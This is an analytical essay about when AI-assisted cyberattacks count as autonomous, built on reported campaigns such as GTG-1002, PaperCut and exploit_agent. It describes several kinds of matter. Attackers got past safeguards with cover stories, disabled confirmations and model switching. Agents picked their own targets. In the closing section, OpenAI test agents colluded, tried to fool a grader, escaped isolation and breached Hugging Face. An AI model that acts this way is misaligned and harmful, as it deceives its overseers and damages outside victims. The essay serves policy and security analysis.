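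The coverage also doesn't establish who wrote the playbooks or what they said, so it is impossible to tell whether they listed exact commands or only described aims. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* quotes Google as saying that the attacker used the chatbot, the prompt and the instructions to "plan, build, and execute" the campaign, so the chatbot may well have drafted some of the text that the agents later followed. It is also unclear whether anyone was monitoring the agents. SiliconANGLE writes that the troubleshooting ran without an operator, while CyberInsider writes only that the agents did not need continuous human input, which would allow for a person checking in every half-hour.

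Google did not treat the theft as fully autonomous. SiliconANGLE reports that the company had not yet seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reports a narrower claim, that Google had not seen AI both discover and exploit previously unknown flaws from start to finish. By that standard, the theft would not count as fully autonomous even if it had run entirely by itself, because it used known techniques. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) describes the agents of this period as working "under human direction", which is true of the six-hour theft if a playbook counts as direction.

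### Whether a detailed playbook disqualifies an attack

The case for disqualifying such an attack has three premises and a conclusion:

- An attack is autonomous only if the AI, and not a person, makes the decisions that determine how it proceeds.
- A decision that a person makes in advance is as much that person's decision as one made during the attack.
- Whoever writes a detailed playbook makes those decisions in advance.
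- Therefore an attack that follows a detailed playbook written by a person is not autonomous.

XBOW is an AI penetration tester that reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws for rewards. The company behind it called it fully autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches disagrees, partly because staff reviewed its findings before submitting them, but also because people wrote its prompts, built its tools and guided its decision logic. In his phrase, a human developer "designs the brain". But if human design ruled out autonomy, no AI system could count as autonomous, since people design all of them.

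The premise about decisions made in advance is hard to reject. A bomber who sets a timer has decided when the bomb goes off as much as one who presses a button. The premise also explains why the Morris worm was not autonomous, since its author made all its decisions before releasing it. But it only establishes who made the decisions, and a rule-maker may care more about how much human work each attack takes. An operator who writes a playbook once can use it against Calder and a thousand other companies without thinking further about any of them. For someone worried about mass attacks, that is very different from a person making the same decisions a thousand times.

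The weakest premise is that the playbook's author has already made the decisions. Calder's attacker might write "search settings files for passwords and try them on other machines" without ever having seen Calder's network. The agent still has to recognise a password in the backup settings, work out which machine accepts it, and judge whether a failed login means the password has expired or belongs to a different account. Similarly, an airline pilot who works through checklists is still flying the plane, because the checklists don't cover everything that happens on a flight. The playbook's author would have made all the decisions only if an ordinary program could follow the playbook, and then the operator would hardly need a language model.

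So the argument works against worm-like playbooks but not against those that leave real choices open. A playbook's length is weak evidence of which kind it is, because fifty pages on general methods may leave more to the model than one page of exact commands.

Suppose two criminals send the same agent into Calder with identical playbooks, one written by a veteran hacker and the other by a chatbot that someone had asked for instructions on robbing small haulage companies. The agent takes the same steps and steals the contracts both times. According to the argument, only the attack that used the veteran's playbook is disqualified from counting as autonomous.

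A defender could accept this by arguing that the second attack involved less human thought and that the chatbot and the agent together did more than the agent alone. This position is coherent for a conduct test, but investigators would have to find out who wrote a text file, and they may not be able to tell from the text itself. Many real playbooks will be mixtures, such as an AI draft that a person has corrected. The playbook used in the six-hour theft may be one of these. Authorship makes no difference to a capability test that measures only the agent, because the agent can do the same things with the text whoever wrote it. If a chatbot can produce the playbook on request, evaluators should ask what the two systems can do together.

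Suppose instead that an expert publishes the playbook, perhaps to help companies test their defences, and a thousand strangers download it. Each adds the name of a target and leaves the AI to run unattended. The expert takes no part in the attacks and may not know they happened, and the operators contribute almost nothing. Yet according to the argument, none of the thousand attacks is autonomous, because a human expert made the decisions.

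Something similar already happens with open-source frameworks, which contain expertise that their users may lack. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers guidance on defending against intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar tools. Matthews reports that attackers used a tool based on another framework, PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses.

Model training gives another reason not to count a public playbook as human direction of a particular attack. Language models learn from public text, including hacking guides. If a model had learned the playbook in training and recalled it at Calder, few people would say that the guide's author was directing the attack. It would be odd for the answer to change because the operator pasted the same text into the prompt. Still, not every attack that uses public material is autonomous. A model that only starts a downloaded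 worm makes only the choices the worm's author left open, and there may be none.

Evaluators testing a model's capability should give it whatever playbooks and frameworks an attacker could easily obtain. One of OpenAI's two routes to its Critical level covers attacks by a model "given only a high level desired goal", which, read literally, excludes a playbook. A model that failed with a bare goal but succeeded with a public playbook would not qualify by that route, even though any attacker could download the playbook. If a private playbook took experts months to write, evaluators could fairly count it as human help. But if that playbook is later published or leaked, a model judged safe without it would need to be tested again.

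## Human approval during the attack

An operator can also leave some decisions until the attack is under way by using approval checkpoints, where the operation stops until a human allows it to continue. At Calder Freight, the framework might find the flaw in the booking form, write the command that exploits it, and then wait for the operator to type "yes" before sending the command.

Two looser arrangements are easy to mistake for a checkpoint. One is monitoring, where the operator watches the agents work and can stop them. In the other, the operator simply finds out in the morning that the contracts have arrived. If the operator falls asleep, an attack with a checkpoint stops at the booking form, but under monitoring the agents carry on to the backup machine and the accounts server, and the operator misses the chance to stop them. If the operator only expects a message in the morning, falling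 asleep makes no difference. A framework that waits sixty seconds for an objection and then proceeds is a form of monitoring, even if its developer labelled the wait an approval.

Similarly, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input, even when an operator is supervising and can override it. By analogy, an intrusion would still count as autonomous if an operator only watched the agent, whereas California's law might treat that as meaningful supervision.

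### The 2025 extortion campaign

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who used Claude Code, a tool that lets the company's Claude models write and run code, to steal data and demand money for not publishing it. According to the report, the campaign may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking".

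Claude scanned thousands of the gateways that employees use to log in to company networks remotely, and helped the criminal break in through vulnerable ones. It collected passwords and disguised hacking tools as Microsoft programs so that antivirus software would miss them. When early attempts at evasion failed, it came up with others. It then copied bank details, patient records and export-controlled defence documents, studied the victims' finances to work out how much ransom to demand, and wrote alarming notes that appeared when the victims' computers started up. The ransoms ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually due within two or three days.

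The criminal had given Claude a standing instruction file with preferred methods, target priorities and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic regarded the file as only a guide, because Claude still decided how to enter networks, which data to take and how to word the threats. But the criminal also gave orders during the attack. Anthropic's simulated examples of the sessions include requests to repair a broken tool, extract password databases and find a victim's financial systems.

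Anthropic has described this campaign in two different ways. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as OODA Loop reports. By November, Anthropic was writing that humans had remained "very much in the loop". Both can be true, since a person can give the orders while an AI carries out every phase. Under a rule worded like Meta's threshold, which refers to an "automated end-to-end" compromise, whether the campaign qualifies could depend on which description is used.

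According to one of the simulated session summaries, the criminal had also "disabled confirmations". Claude Code normally asks its user before it runs certain commands, so the criminal had probably switched those requests off. If so, the more closely directed of the two campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2025 had few formal checkpoints. They may have been unnecessary, because an agent that waits for a new order after each task goes no further until a person gives one. A rule that counted only explicit approvals would miss this kind of control.

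### GTG-1002, phase by phase

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main source on the espionage operation whose framework Irregular analysed. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected.

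The operators persuaded Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that groups of Claude Code agents then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

| Phase | What Claude did | What the humans did |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Very little | Entered a target and supplied the cover story |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks, services and login systems, for several targets at once | Received a summary of the findings |
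| Exploitation | Found a flaw, wrote an exploit, tested it and, once approved, used it to get in | Reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation |
| Credential theft and lateral movement | Extracted credentials and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised their use, at least on sensitive systems |
| Data collection | Searched databases, copied records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved the final exfiltration targets |
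| Documentation | Wrote up the credentials, systems and methods | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

In Anthropic's example, a human approved exploitation only after Claude had written an exploit and confirmed that it worked. Claude had found a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. It confirmed the exploit from "callback responses", which normally means getting the target's server to contact a machine that the attacker controls. Claude had therefore probably interfered with the victim's server before the human reviewed the findings and approved using the flaw to get a foothold in the network.

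Anthropic gives two accounts of how humans approved the use of stolen credentials. In its overview, humans authorised the use of the credentials for lateral movement. In its detailed account, Claude tried them against databases and other internal systems and worked out by itself which credentials gave access to which systems, while humans authorised access only to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second account is right, humans did not separately approve much of the lateral movement, because trying a password that works logs the attacker in. The practice may also have differed from victim to victim.

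At exfiltration, it again matters whether human approval came before or after the data left the victim's network, and Anthropic doesn't specify which. It lists nine steps that Claude took with one victim's database, including logging in, extracting account details, creating a hidden account for later access, downloading the results to a "local system" and sorting them by value. The human approval follows all nine. If the local system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the network and the human was only choosing what to keep or pass on. If it was a machine inside the network, the human could still have prevented the theft by withholding approval.

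### Four to six decision points

News coverage of GTG-1002 often gives a number for the human decisions. AI News (2025), citing Anthropic's "forensic analysis", reported that humans intervened at "just four to six critical decision points per campaign". The number comes from a shorter post that Anthropic published on 13 November 2025, and does not appear in the full report of the same title. The post says "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", but AI News dropped the "perhaps". Anthropic did not list the points or explain how it had counted them.

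The four to six human decisions per campaign can be roughly reconstructed. Four would be choosing the target, approving the exploitation, authorising the use of credentials and deciding on the exfiltration. The other two could be permitting entry to a sensitive system and handing access to another team. "Campaign" probably means the attack on one target, since the full report describes operators as starting a campaign by entering a target. If all 30 or so attacks had run their full course, the operators would have made between 120 and 180 decisions. Most of the attacks seem to have failed, so the real total was presumably lower.

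Anthropic also describes the human role in ways that point to opposite legal results. It calls GTG-1002 the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", and a few pages later uses the heading "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision". The post says "without substantial human intervention". These descriptions are compatible, because thousands of individual actions took place without a human, and humans supervised at a few points between them. But if a model caused a disaster in this way, its developer could quote Anthropic's heading as evidence of meaningful supervision, which would take the attack outside California's clause.

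### What makes an approval a decision

Diplomats and researchers have argued for more than a decade about a similar problem with weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. The group argued that a person who presses a button whenever a computer recommends firing has very little control over the weapon.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey later set out five levels of control. At the strictest level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. Further down, software picks the target and a person must approve it (an approval checkpoint). Below that, the person has only a limited time to veto the attack, and at the last level no human is involved. Sharkey was wary even of required approval, because people tend to accept a computer's recommendation and stop looking for evidence against it, which psychologists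 call automation bias. For the strictest level, he wanted the commander to know the situation around the target, take an active part in the decision, have enough time to deliberate and be able to call off the attack quickly.

Adapted to intrusions, these requirements give four conditions for treating an approval as a decision:

- **Power to block.** If Calder's attacker types "no", the framework must not send the command anyway.
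- **Enough information.** The attacker must know roughly what the command will do and what the agent has found, in a form that allows some checking.
- **Enough time.** The attacker must be able to read and think about the request before answering.
- **A real chance of refusal.** There must be some request that this attacker would turn down.

Human approval is only nominal if the person giving it lacks the information, time or willingness to refuse, even if a refusal would have stopped the framework from proceeding.

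Experience with weapons suggests that people under pressure often approve a system's decisions in name only. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and its operators accepted this and fired, although they could have waited. A British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if they had delayed. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that some Israeli intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked for bombing in Gaza, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts examine targets independently.

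The comparison with meaningful human control is limited because its advocates want a person who will protect civilians and obey the law, while Calder's attacker has no such duty. The attacker might refuse a request because the action could set off an alarm or because the data is worthless. An attacker's approval can therefore meet all four conditions without protecting the victim. It would still be a human decision, which is what a rule about autonomy requires, but it gives rule-makers little reason to expect that people in the loop will show restraint.

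### The conditions applied to GTG-1002

The operators could probably block the agents from moving to active exploitation. Anthropic describes human authorisation as "required" before that step, and the agents wrote up their findings for review at that point. It is unclear whether the framework's code enforced the wait or the operators had only told Claude to ask first. The difference matters because an agent can disregard an instruction more easily than it can get past a program that withholds the next task.

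The reviewers' information is a weaker point, because they worked from summaries that Claude wrote, which were not always accurate. But Irregular describes human checks, so the reviewers did not rely on the summaries alone. Testing a password before relying on it is more than rubber-stamping, so these checks are better evidence of real decisions than the approvals themselves.

In Anthropic's two worked examples, people were active for between 2 and 20 minutes after the AI had worked for hours, which is enough time to read a summary but not to retrace the work behind it. The operators were under less time pressure than a missile crew, since a request to copy a database could usually wait until the next day. However, Anthropic does not report how many people handled requests or how many attacks each had to follow, and ten minutes is comfortable only when it is spent on a single target.

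No public evidence shows whether the operators would have refused anything. Anthropic does not mention any request that they rejected, narrowed or sent back for more work, but it also does not say that they approved everything. Their decisions about how much data to take and keep suggest that they left some out. Anthropic may not know much more, because it could see only what passed through Claude. A session could end because the operator refused to approve an exploit or because they lost interest in the target, and Anthropic might not be able to tell which.

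### Whether any checkpoint is enough

Even if the operators approved every request, one could argue that the checkpoints kept the campaign from being autonomous, because any human approval before an irreversible step is enough. Calder can change a stolen password, but it can't undo the theft of its contracts, so whoever must approve the exfiltration has the final say over the part of the attack that does lasting damage. This standard is also practical, because investigators can find a checkpoint in the framework's code without working out what the operator was thinking. And a checkpoint gives a person the chance to stop before that damage is done, perhaps out of fear of prison.

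Nominal approvals count too, which is a problem because a criminal who types "yes" to every request without reading it contributes no more than a two-line program that does the same. An operator could add such a step on purpose to keep an attack outside a rule. Irreversible steps can also be hard to locate. In the GTG-1002 database example, the data may have left the victim's systems before anyone approved anything.

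The opposing view, that a checkpoint defeats autonomy only if it changes the outcome, is too strict if taken literally. It does handle the criminal who never reads the requests, since the attack would have gone the same way without the approvals, only faster. But a judge who carefully reads twenty warrant applications and signs them all because they are well founded has still decided each one. The literal version also makes the answer depend on luck, because if two operators were equally careful and only one happened to receive a bad request and reject it, only the other's attack would count as autonomous.

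A better test is whether the operator would have refused a bad request. An operator who approved every request can still have made a real decision each time. Investigators would need evidence of attention, such as earlier refusals, questions sent back to the agent, changes to its plan, or longer pauses over difficult requests than over easy ones. If an operator took three seconds over every request, regardless of content, the approvals were probably nominal. By this standard, GTG-1002 was probably not autonomous from start to finish, mainly because people checked what Claude gave them. The long stretches between approvals, which covered most of the technical work, were autonomous.

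Approval checkpoints matter much less under a capability test, because evaluators can automatically approve every request and see how far the agent gets.

### Operators who mostly watch

Some attackers still direct the AI closely. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies, using Claude Code to write exploits and map the networks. Check Point Research (2026) counts 1,088 prompts from the operator and 5,317 commands executed by the AI, or about five commands per prompt. Because the operator was already directing the AI so often, separate approval checkpoints would have added little.

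Many operators of ARTEX, a framework that needs only a target and an objective, do far less. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) notes that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) has better evidence of what the operators do during that time, because its researchers could look inside the attackers' consoles. They found ten installations that exposed their full databases, including the operators' instructions, as Gibson's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) explains.

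After setting a goal, these operators mostly checked progress, for example by asking whether the agents had got into a target yet, and occasionally changed the priorities. In one campaign against cryptocurrency services, 292 objectives led to 400,791 agent messages, nearly 1,400 for each objective, with no further prompting. In another case, the agents identified and carried out a supply chain compromise (breaking into a supplier to reach its customers) without a human suggesting it. The agents acted without waiting for permission, though the operators could presumably have stopped them at any time.

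When safeguards on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model were triggered, one operator switched to more permissive Chinese models. This human intervention during the attack may have done more to keep it going than any number of approvals, but a rule based only on checkpoints would not count it.

*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) includes a description of hackers as "AI agent babysitters". In its main example, which involved even less supervision than that, a hacker released agents against more than 1,200 websites on 25 September 2026. Over the following weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies with no further work from the hacker. The attack that Google's analysts attributed to exploit_agent was similar in this respect. Until then, Otto writes, Google had mainly seen attackers use AI to speed up work that people still directed.

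The number of targets helps to explain why operators have moved from approving agents' actions to watching them. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises an account by the security company CrowdStrike of a China-linked group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. A human directed a hierarchy of agents that shared what they had learned and changed course when something blocked them. Six human decisions per organisation, the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002, would have meant about 109 decisions a day, or 18 hours of work at ten minutes each.

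## Who chooses the target

An operator who approves nothing during an attack on more than 200 organisations may still have written the list of victims. The choice of victim seems a natural place to look for human direction because it determines who is harmed. A target can be chosen at several levels, and a person can choose at one level while the AI chooses at the others.

### Levels of target selection

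The broadest level of target is a kind of victim, such as haulage companies, French websites or anyone who runs a particular program. The next level down is a named organisation, such as Calder Freight. An attacker who gets into Calder then has to pick machines, such as the backup machine and the accounts server, and finally the data to take from them, perhaps the contracts, the payroll or everything.

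An operator who types "get the customer contracts from Calder Freight" has chosen the organisation and the data but not the machines. If the operator instead types "find small haulage companies with weak websites and take whatever would sell", they have chosen only a kind of victim. The agent might then choose Calder because its booking page runs outdated software, and the operator might not see the company's name until the contracts arrive. In GTG-1002, people named the organisations and Claude picked the systems within them.

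Many attackers start with a flaw in a program and attack whoever runs it, rather than first choosing a kind of victim. The kind of victim then depends on who bought the program, and the attacker may not know or care who that is.

### The definition of an autonomous weapon

Target selection is central to how the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons. The current version, issued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a ship chosen by an officer is therefore semi-autonomous, however advanced its steering. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives on their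 source. Analysts often cite it as an autonomous weapon, even though people decide where it flies and that it will attack radars.

The directive expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it applies to intrusions only by analogy. The word "further" in its definition is still useful there. Somebody activates every weapon, and under the definition that doesn't make the weapon less autonomous. By the same reasoning, a person who has only installed an attack tool and switched it on hasn't made the attack less autonomous.

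The idea of a single moment of selection doesn't fit intrusions well. A missile selects a target and hits it, but an agent that has broken into Calder's web server still has to select the backup machine, the accounts server and the contracts. The operator usually can't choose these beforehand because nobody outside Calder knows how its network is laid out. If each machine counts as a target, almost any agent that can move laterally on its own meets the definition, even when a person named the victim. If only the organisation counts, GTG-1002 doesn't meet the definition.

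Which level matters also depends on the harm. An intruder who takes control of a web server that holds little of value leaves Calder with some repair work. Most of the damage comes later, from the choice of data, so a definition that covers only the choice of organisation would leave out the choices that determine how bad the attack is.

### How exploit_agent finds a flaw and uses it

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, describes the closest thing on record to an intrusion tool that selects and engages targets by itself. According to Otto, Google had not previously identified attackers who automated the whole process from finding a flaw to exploiting it.

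Suppose Calder's booking site runs on a popular web application, and the application's maker publishes a security update. The tool exploit_agent, which links several AI agents running on commercial and local models, compares such applications before and after each update. It might detect that the new version checks what customers type into the address field. It then infers that the old version did not, writes an exploit for the missing check and runs it against sites that still have the old version. Calder is exposed until someone there installs the update. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), the tool can launch its attack without seeking approval or needing more instructions.

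The public accounts explain much more clearly how the system finds a flaw than how it finds websites with that flaw. An operator may have supplied a list of sites, or the system may have searched for them. The accounts also don't establish who chose the applications to study, a choice that limits who can become a victim.

The traces of human involvement include the installation, the access keys and the Russian-language configuration file. The file contained an instruction to enter the keys there and not in a chat, which suggests that its author expected someone else to run the tool and that this person could also send the tool messages. These traces are little evidence of who chose the victims, and all of them are compatible with an attack that ran unattended once started.

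The apparent interest in French media, entertainment and education sites, by contrast, may reflect a human choice of category. Otto attributes the finding to victim data on the server, while Information Age attributes it to telemetry and writes that the operator was specifically targeting these sites. But a concentration of victims is weak evidence of intent. The operator may have asked for French media companies or bought a list of websites that happened to be French, or the flawed application may be popular in France.

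Google did not attribute the operation to a named group or state. It also did not disclose the number of victims, as Matthews notes, so it is hard to judge whether the French sites were most of them or only a few.

It is also somewhat unclear how much of the intrusion the system automated. According to Otto, no human was in the loop at any stage. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google's threat group, made a narrower claim to Information Age, saying that the attackers had used language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. Her claim doesn't cover what happened after entry. On the same server, Google found scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords, installing webshells (hidden pages that let an attacker control a hacked web server) and deleting those of rival attackers. The coverage doesn't establish whether an agent or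 a person ran these scripts, so it is unclear who chose the machines and the data.

Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious than the headlines, describing a system set up to go from a published fix to "an attempted break-in without a person steering each step". Some attempts probably succeeded, since the server held stolen data, but a person could have collected that data after the system gained access.

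### The PaperCut campaign

An attack on PaperCut, an Australian program that schools and businesses use to manage printing, left more evidence of how victims were chosen. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* dates the start to 31 August 2026, when an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI to build exploits for two recently disclosed flaws. The attacker tested them in a private laboratory and then released hundreds of agents. The agents compromised at least 440 installations, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. At one point, they compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. No person was choosing victims by name at that speed, so the selection must have happened earlier or without a person.

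Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reconstructs much of the selection from files that the attacker had left exposed on the internet. It worked like a funnel:

- **Collection.** Scripts merged several lists of servers, some of them from Netlas, a service that scans the internet. The broadest list held 4,107 internet addresses.
- **Exclusion.** A script estimated the country of each address and removed those in 28 countries.
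- **Reachability.** Other scripts checked whether each server responded and was running PaperCut, so that the attacker did not waste the slower exploit on dead addresses.
- **Attack.** On 1 September the attack software received 517 targets.
- **Sorting.** The scripts removed finished systems from the list and grouped the failures by cause, so that each group could get a different kind of second attempt.

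Ordinary code did most of this. In Blackpoint Cyber's reading, the AI helped to write and repair that code, work out why attempts had failed and revise the list of systems to try next. Progress notes in the files read as though an AI assistant had written them for a human, and they mention material "requested by user" and a scan that the user had interrupted. The files do not include the original Netlas search or the process that produced the largest list. Information Age reports that language models helped to compile the target lists, but this does not mean that the models decided who belonged on them. Blackpoint Cyber found nothing to show that a model had chosen hundreds of targets and compromised them without human involvement, and it concluded that the campaign was not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation.

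The clearest human choice in the campaign was which countries to exclude. The exclusion list, which GreyNoise traces to the attacker's earlier campaigns, covered Russia and much of the former Soviet Union, along with China, Iran, Brazil, South Africa and others. GreyNoise's count of victims by country still includes 20 in excluded countries, or about one in 22. (*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) lists Russia among the excluded countries with victims, but GreyNoise's count has no Russian victims.) GreyNoise treats these cases as agents deviating from their instructions and is uncertain why they did.

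The agents may have attacked many of these victims before the exclusion of their countries took effect, in which case the agents did not disobey any instruction. Blackpoint Cyber found that the exclusions changed during the campaign, and that a later instruction was to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 victims. The script could also have placed some addresses in the wrong country. Even if either explanation is right, the operator's choice of category did not reliably determine who the victims were.

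Education was by far the largest sector, with 204 of the 440 victims, but GreyNoise thinks this is more likely because schools are heavy users of PaperCut than because the attacker was targeting them. The same caution applies to inferring a deliberate choice of target from the French websites in the exploit_agent case.

The PaperCut attacker may not yet have chosen which data to steal. Nevan Beal, an analyst at Blackpoint Cyber, said in The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) that the company could not confirm the campaign's goal. The methods were consistent with gaining access first and exploiting it later, but the evidence did not establish whether the attacker was a broker who sells access to other criminals. If so, a buyer who had no part in the break-in might decide which school's records to steal.

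### An agent that picked its own victims

In a smaller campaign, an AI agent made many more of the choices. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran a DeepSeek model through an agent framework called Hermes and gave it orders over Telegram. The researchers recovered the log of one session from 7 May 2026 and found no operator input after the initial task.

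The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations on the internet and identified one running a vulnerable version, but failed to break in because the settings blocked the exploit. It then judged Langflow too small to be worth more effort, compared how widely people used ten families of software, and looked for recent exploits that were popular on GitHub. It settled on n8n, a program for automating office tasks, which had 25,209 installations exposed in China alone. It sampled about 100 of these addresses, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. It failed again because the forms the exploit needed were behind a login.

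An AI chose the software, the sample and the individual machines. It is less clear who chose China. The agent searched for Chinese installations, but the attacker could have specified the country in the original task.

The same attacker also worked by hand, with better results, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The attacker went after a Malaysian government body for several days, adjusting the method and hiding the source of the traffic. In this campaign at least, the person concentrated on a particular victim and left the indiscriminate searching to the agent. Every attack in the agent's session failed, so choosing victims independently does not show that an agent can break into them.

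| Case | Kind of victim | Organisation | Machines inside it | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Probably people | People | Mostly Claude | Claude sorted it and people approved the final selection |
| exploit_agent | Possibly people, if the French pattern was deliberate | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| PaperCut | A person excluded countries and probably chose the software | Scripts working from scan results | Agents and scripts | Not known, and perhaps left to a buyer |
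| Hermes session | The agent chose the software; the choice of country is unclear | The agent, from search results | None reached | None reached |

### Whether choosing a category defeats autonomy

One could argue that a person who tells an agent to attack French media companies has made the decision that matters most. The operator has chosen whom to harm, perhaps for political reasons, and the agent only carries out that decision. A court would hold the operator responsible. On this view, an AI that works through a category someone else has chosen is no more autonomous than a burglar's accomplice ordered to rob every house on a street.

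But the accomplice still decides which window to break, and responsibility is a separate question from autonomy. The owner of a dangerous dog can be liable for a bite they did not direct. Similarly, an operator can be held responsible for everything the agent does even if the attack is autonomous.

The claim also excludes too much. Nearly every attack has a category of target, even if it is only "whoever runs this program". If choosing one disqualified an attack, the only autonomous attacks would be those that no human ordered, such as the breach of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. The Morris worm's author chose a category too, since the worm could infect only certain kinds of computer, but the worm was automated because he had also written its rules for everything else.

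Categories vary widely in size. "The haulage company with sixty employees on Mill Road" probably describes only Calder, so an operator who types it has effectively named the victim. "Installations of n8n in China" describes 25,209 systems, and the agent that sampled 100 of them passed over more than 99 percent. A category that broad limits where the agent looks but leaves it nearly all of the choice. The weapons directive similarly requires an operator to have selected "specific" groups of targets for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, so choosing the category of enemy radars does not make the Harpy semi-autonomous.

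The reasons for having an autonomy trigger support the same conclusion. Naming a category of ten thousand companies takes no more work than naming a category of ten, so the choice of category doesn't limit the scale of an attack. It also does little to restrain the attacker. Someone who types "Calder Freight" might look the company up, discover that it delivers medicines to hospitals, and reconsider, but someone who types "haulage companies" never has that occasion. The operator of the PaperCut campaign showed some restraint towards whole countries, but probably never considered the American high school where the agents went from first entry to full control of the network in seven minutes.

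A human's choice of target category should not disqualify an intrusion from counting as autonomous unless the category is so narrow that it amounts to naming the victim. But even when no person chose the victims, the AI may not have chosen them either. In the PaperCut campaign, a fixed rule selected servers that were vulnerable, reachable and outside the excluded countries, and an ordinary program could apply that rule. Neither a human nor an AI decided to single out a particular school, so target selection was automated, like the spread of a worm. The Hermes agent came closer to autonomous selection because it compared one program with another and abandoned a poor prospect.

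Naming an organisation is a more substantial human decision, and it could reasonably count against autonomy under a conduct test concerned with restraint. But a general rule that naming the target disqualifies an intrusion would be too lenient on attackers. An agent that is given only the name "Calder Freight" and does the rest has carried out the whole intrusion, and many operators could each supply a different name. OpenAI's Critical threshold can cover such cases, because a "high level desired goal" can include a victim's name.

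In a capability test, the evaluators normally supply the target because they can't let an agent pick victims on the open internet. They can still measure target selection by building several simulated companies in a cyber range, giving the agent only a category of target, and recording which companies it attacks.

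## Attacks that no human ordered

In the campaigns examined so far, a person wanted an attack, even if software picked the victims. AI systems have also attacked outsiders while working on tasks that did not call for an attack. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, experimental agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The task OpenAI had set

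OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available with safeguards. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to find the limit of what the models could do.

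The test, called ExploitGym, required each agent to use a specified flaw in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and written by two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research. They found that agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

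ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Nobody made these tasks impossible on purpose. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and many of the agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Some agents handed out assignments, and some persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the specified flaw, but they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way, so they began looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI ran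 no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

After reaching the internet, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Early the next day the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal internal files, and hundreds of other agents joined in. By that afternoon they could run their own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

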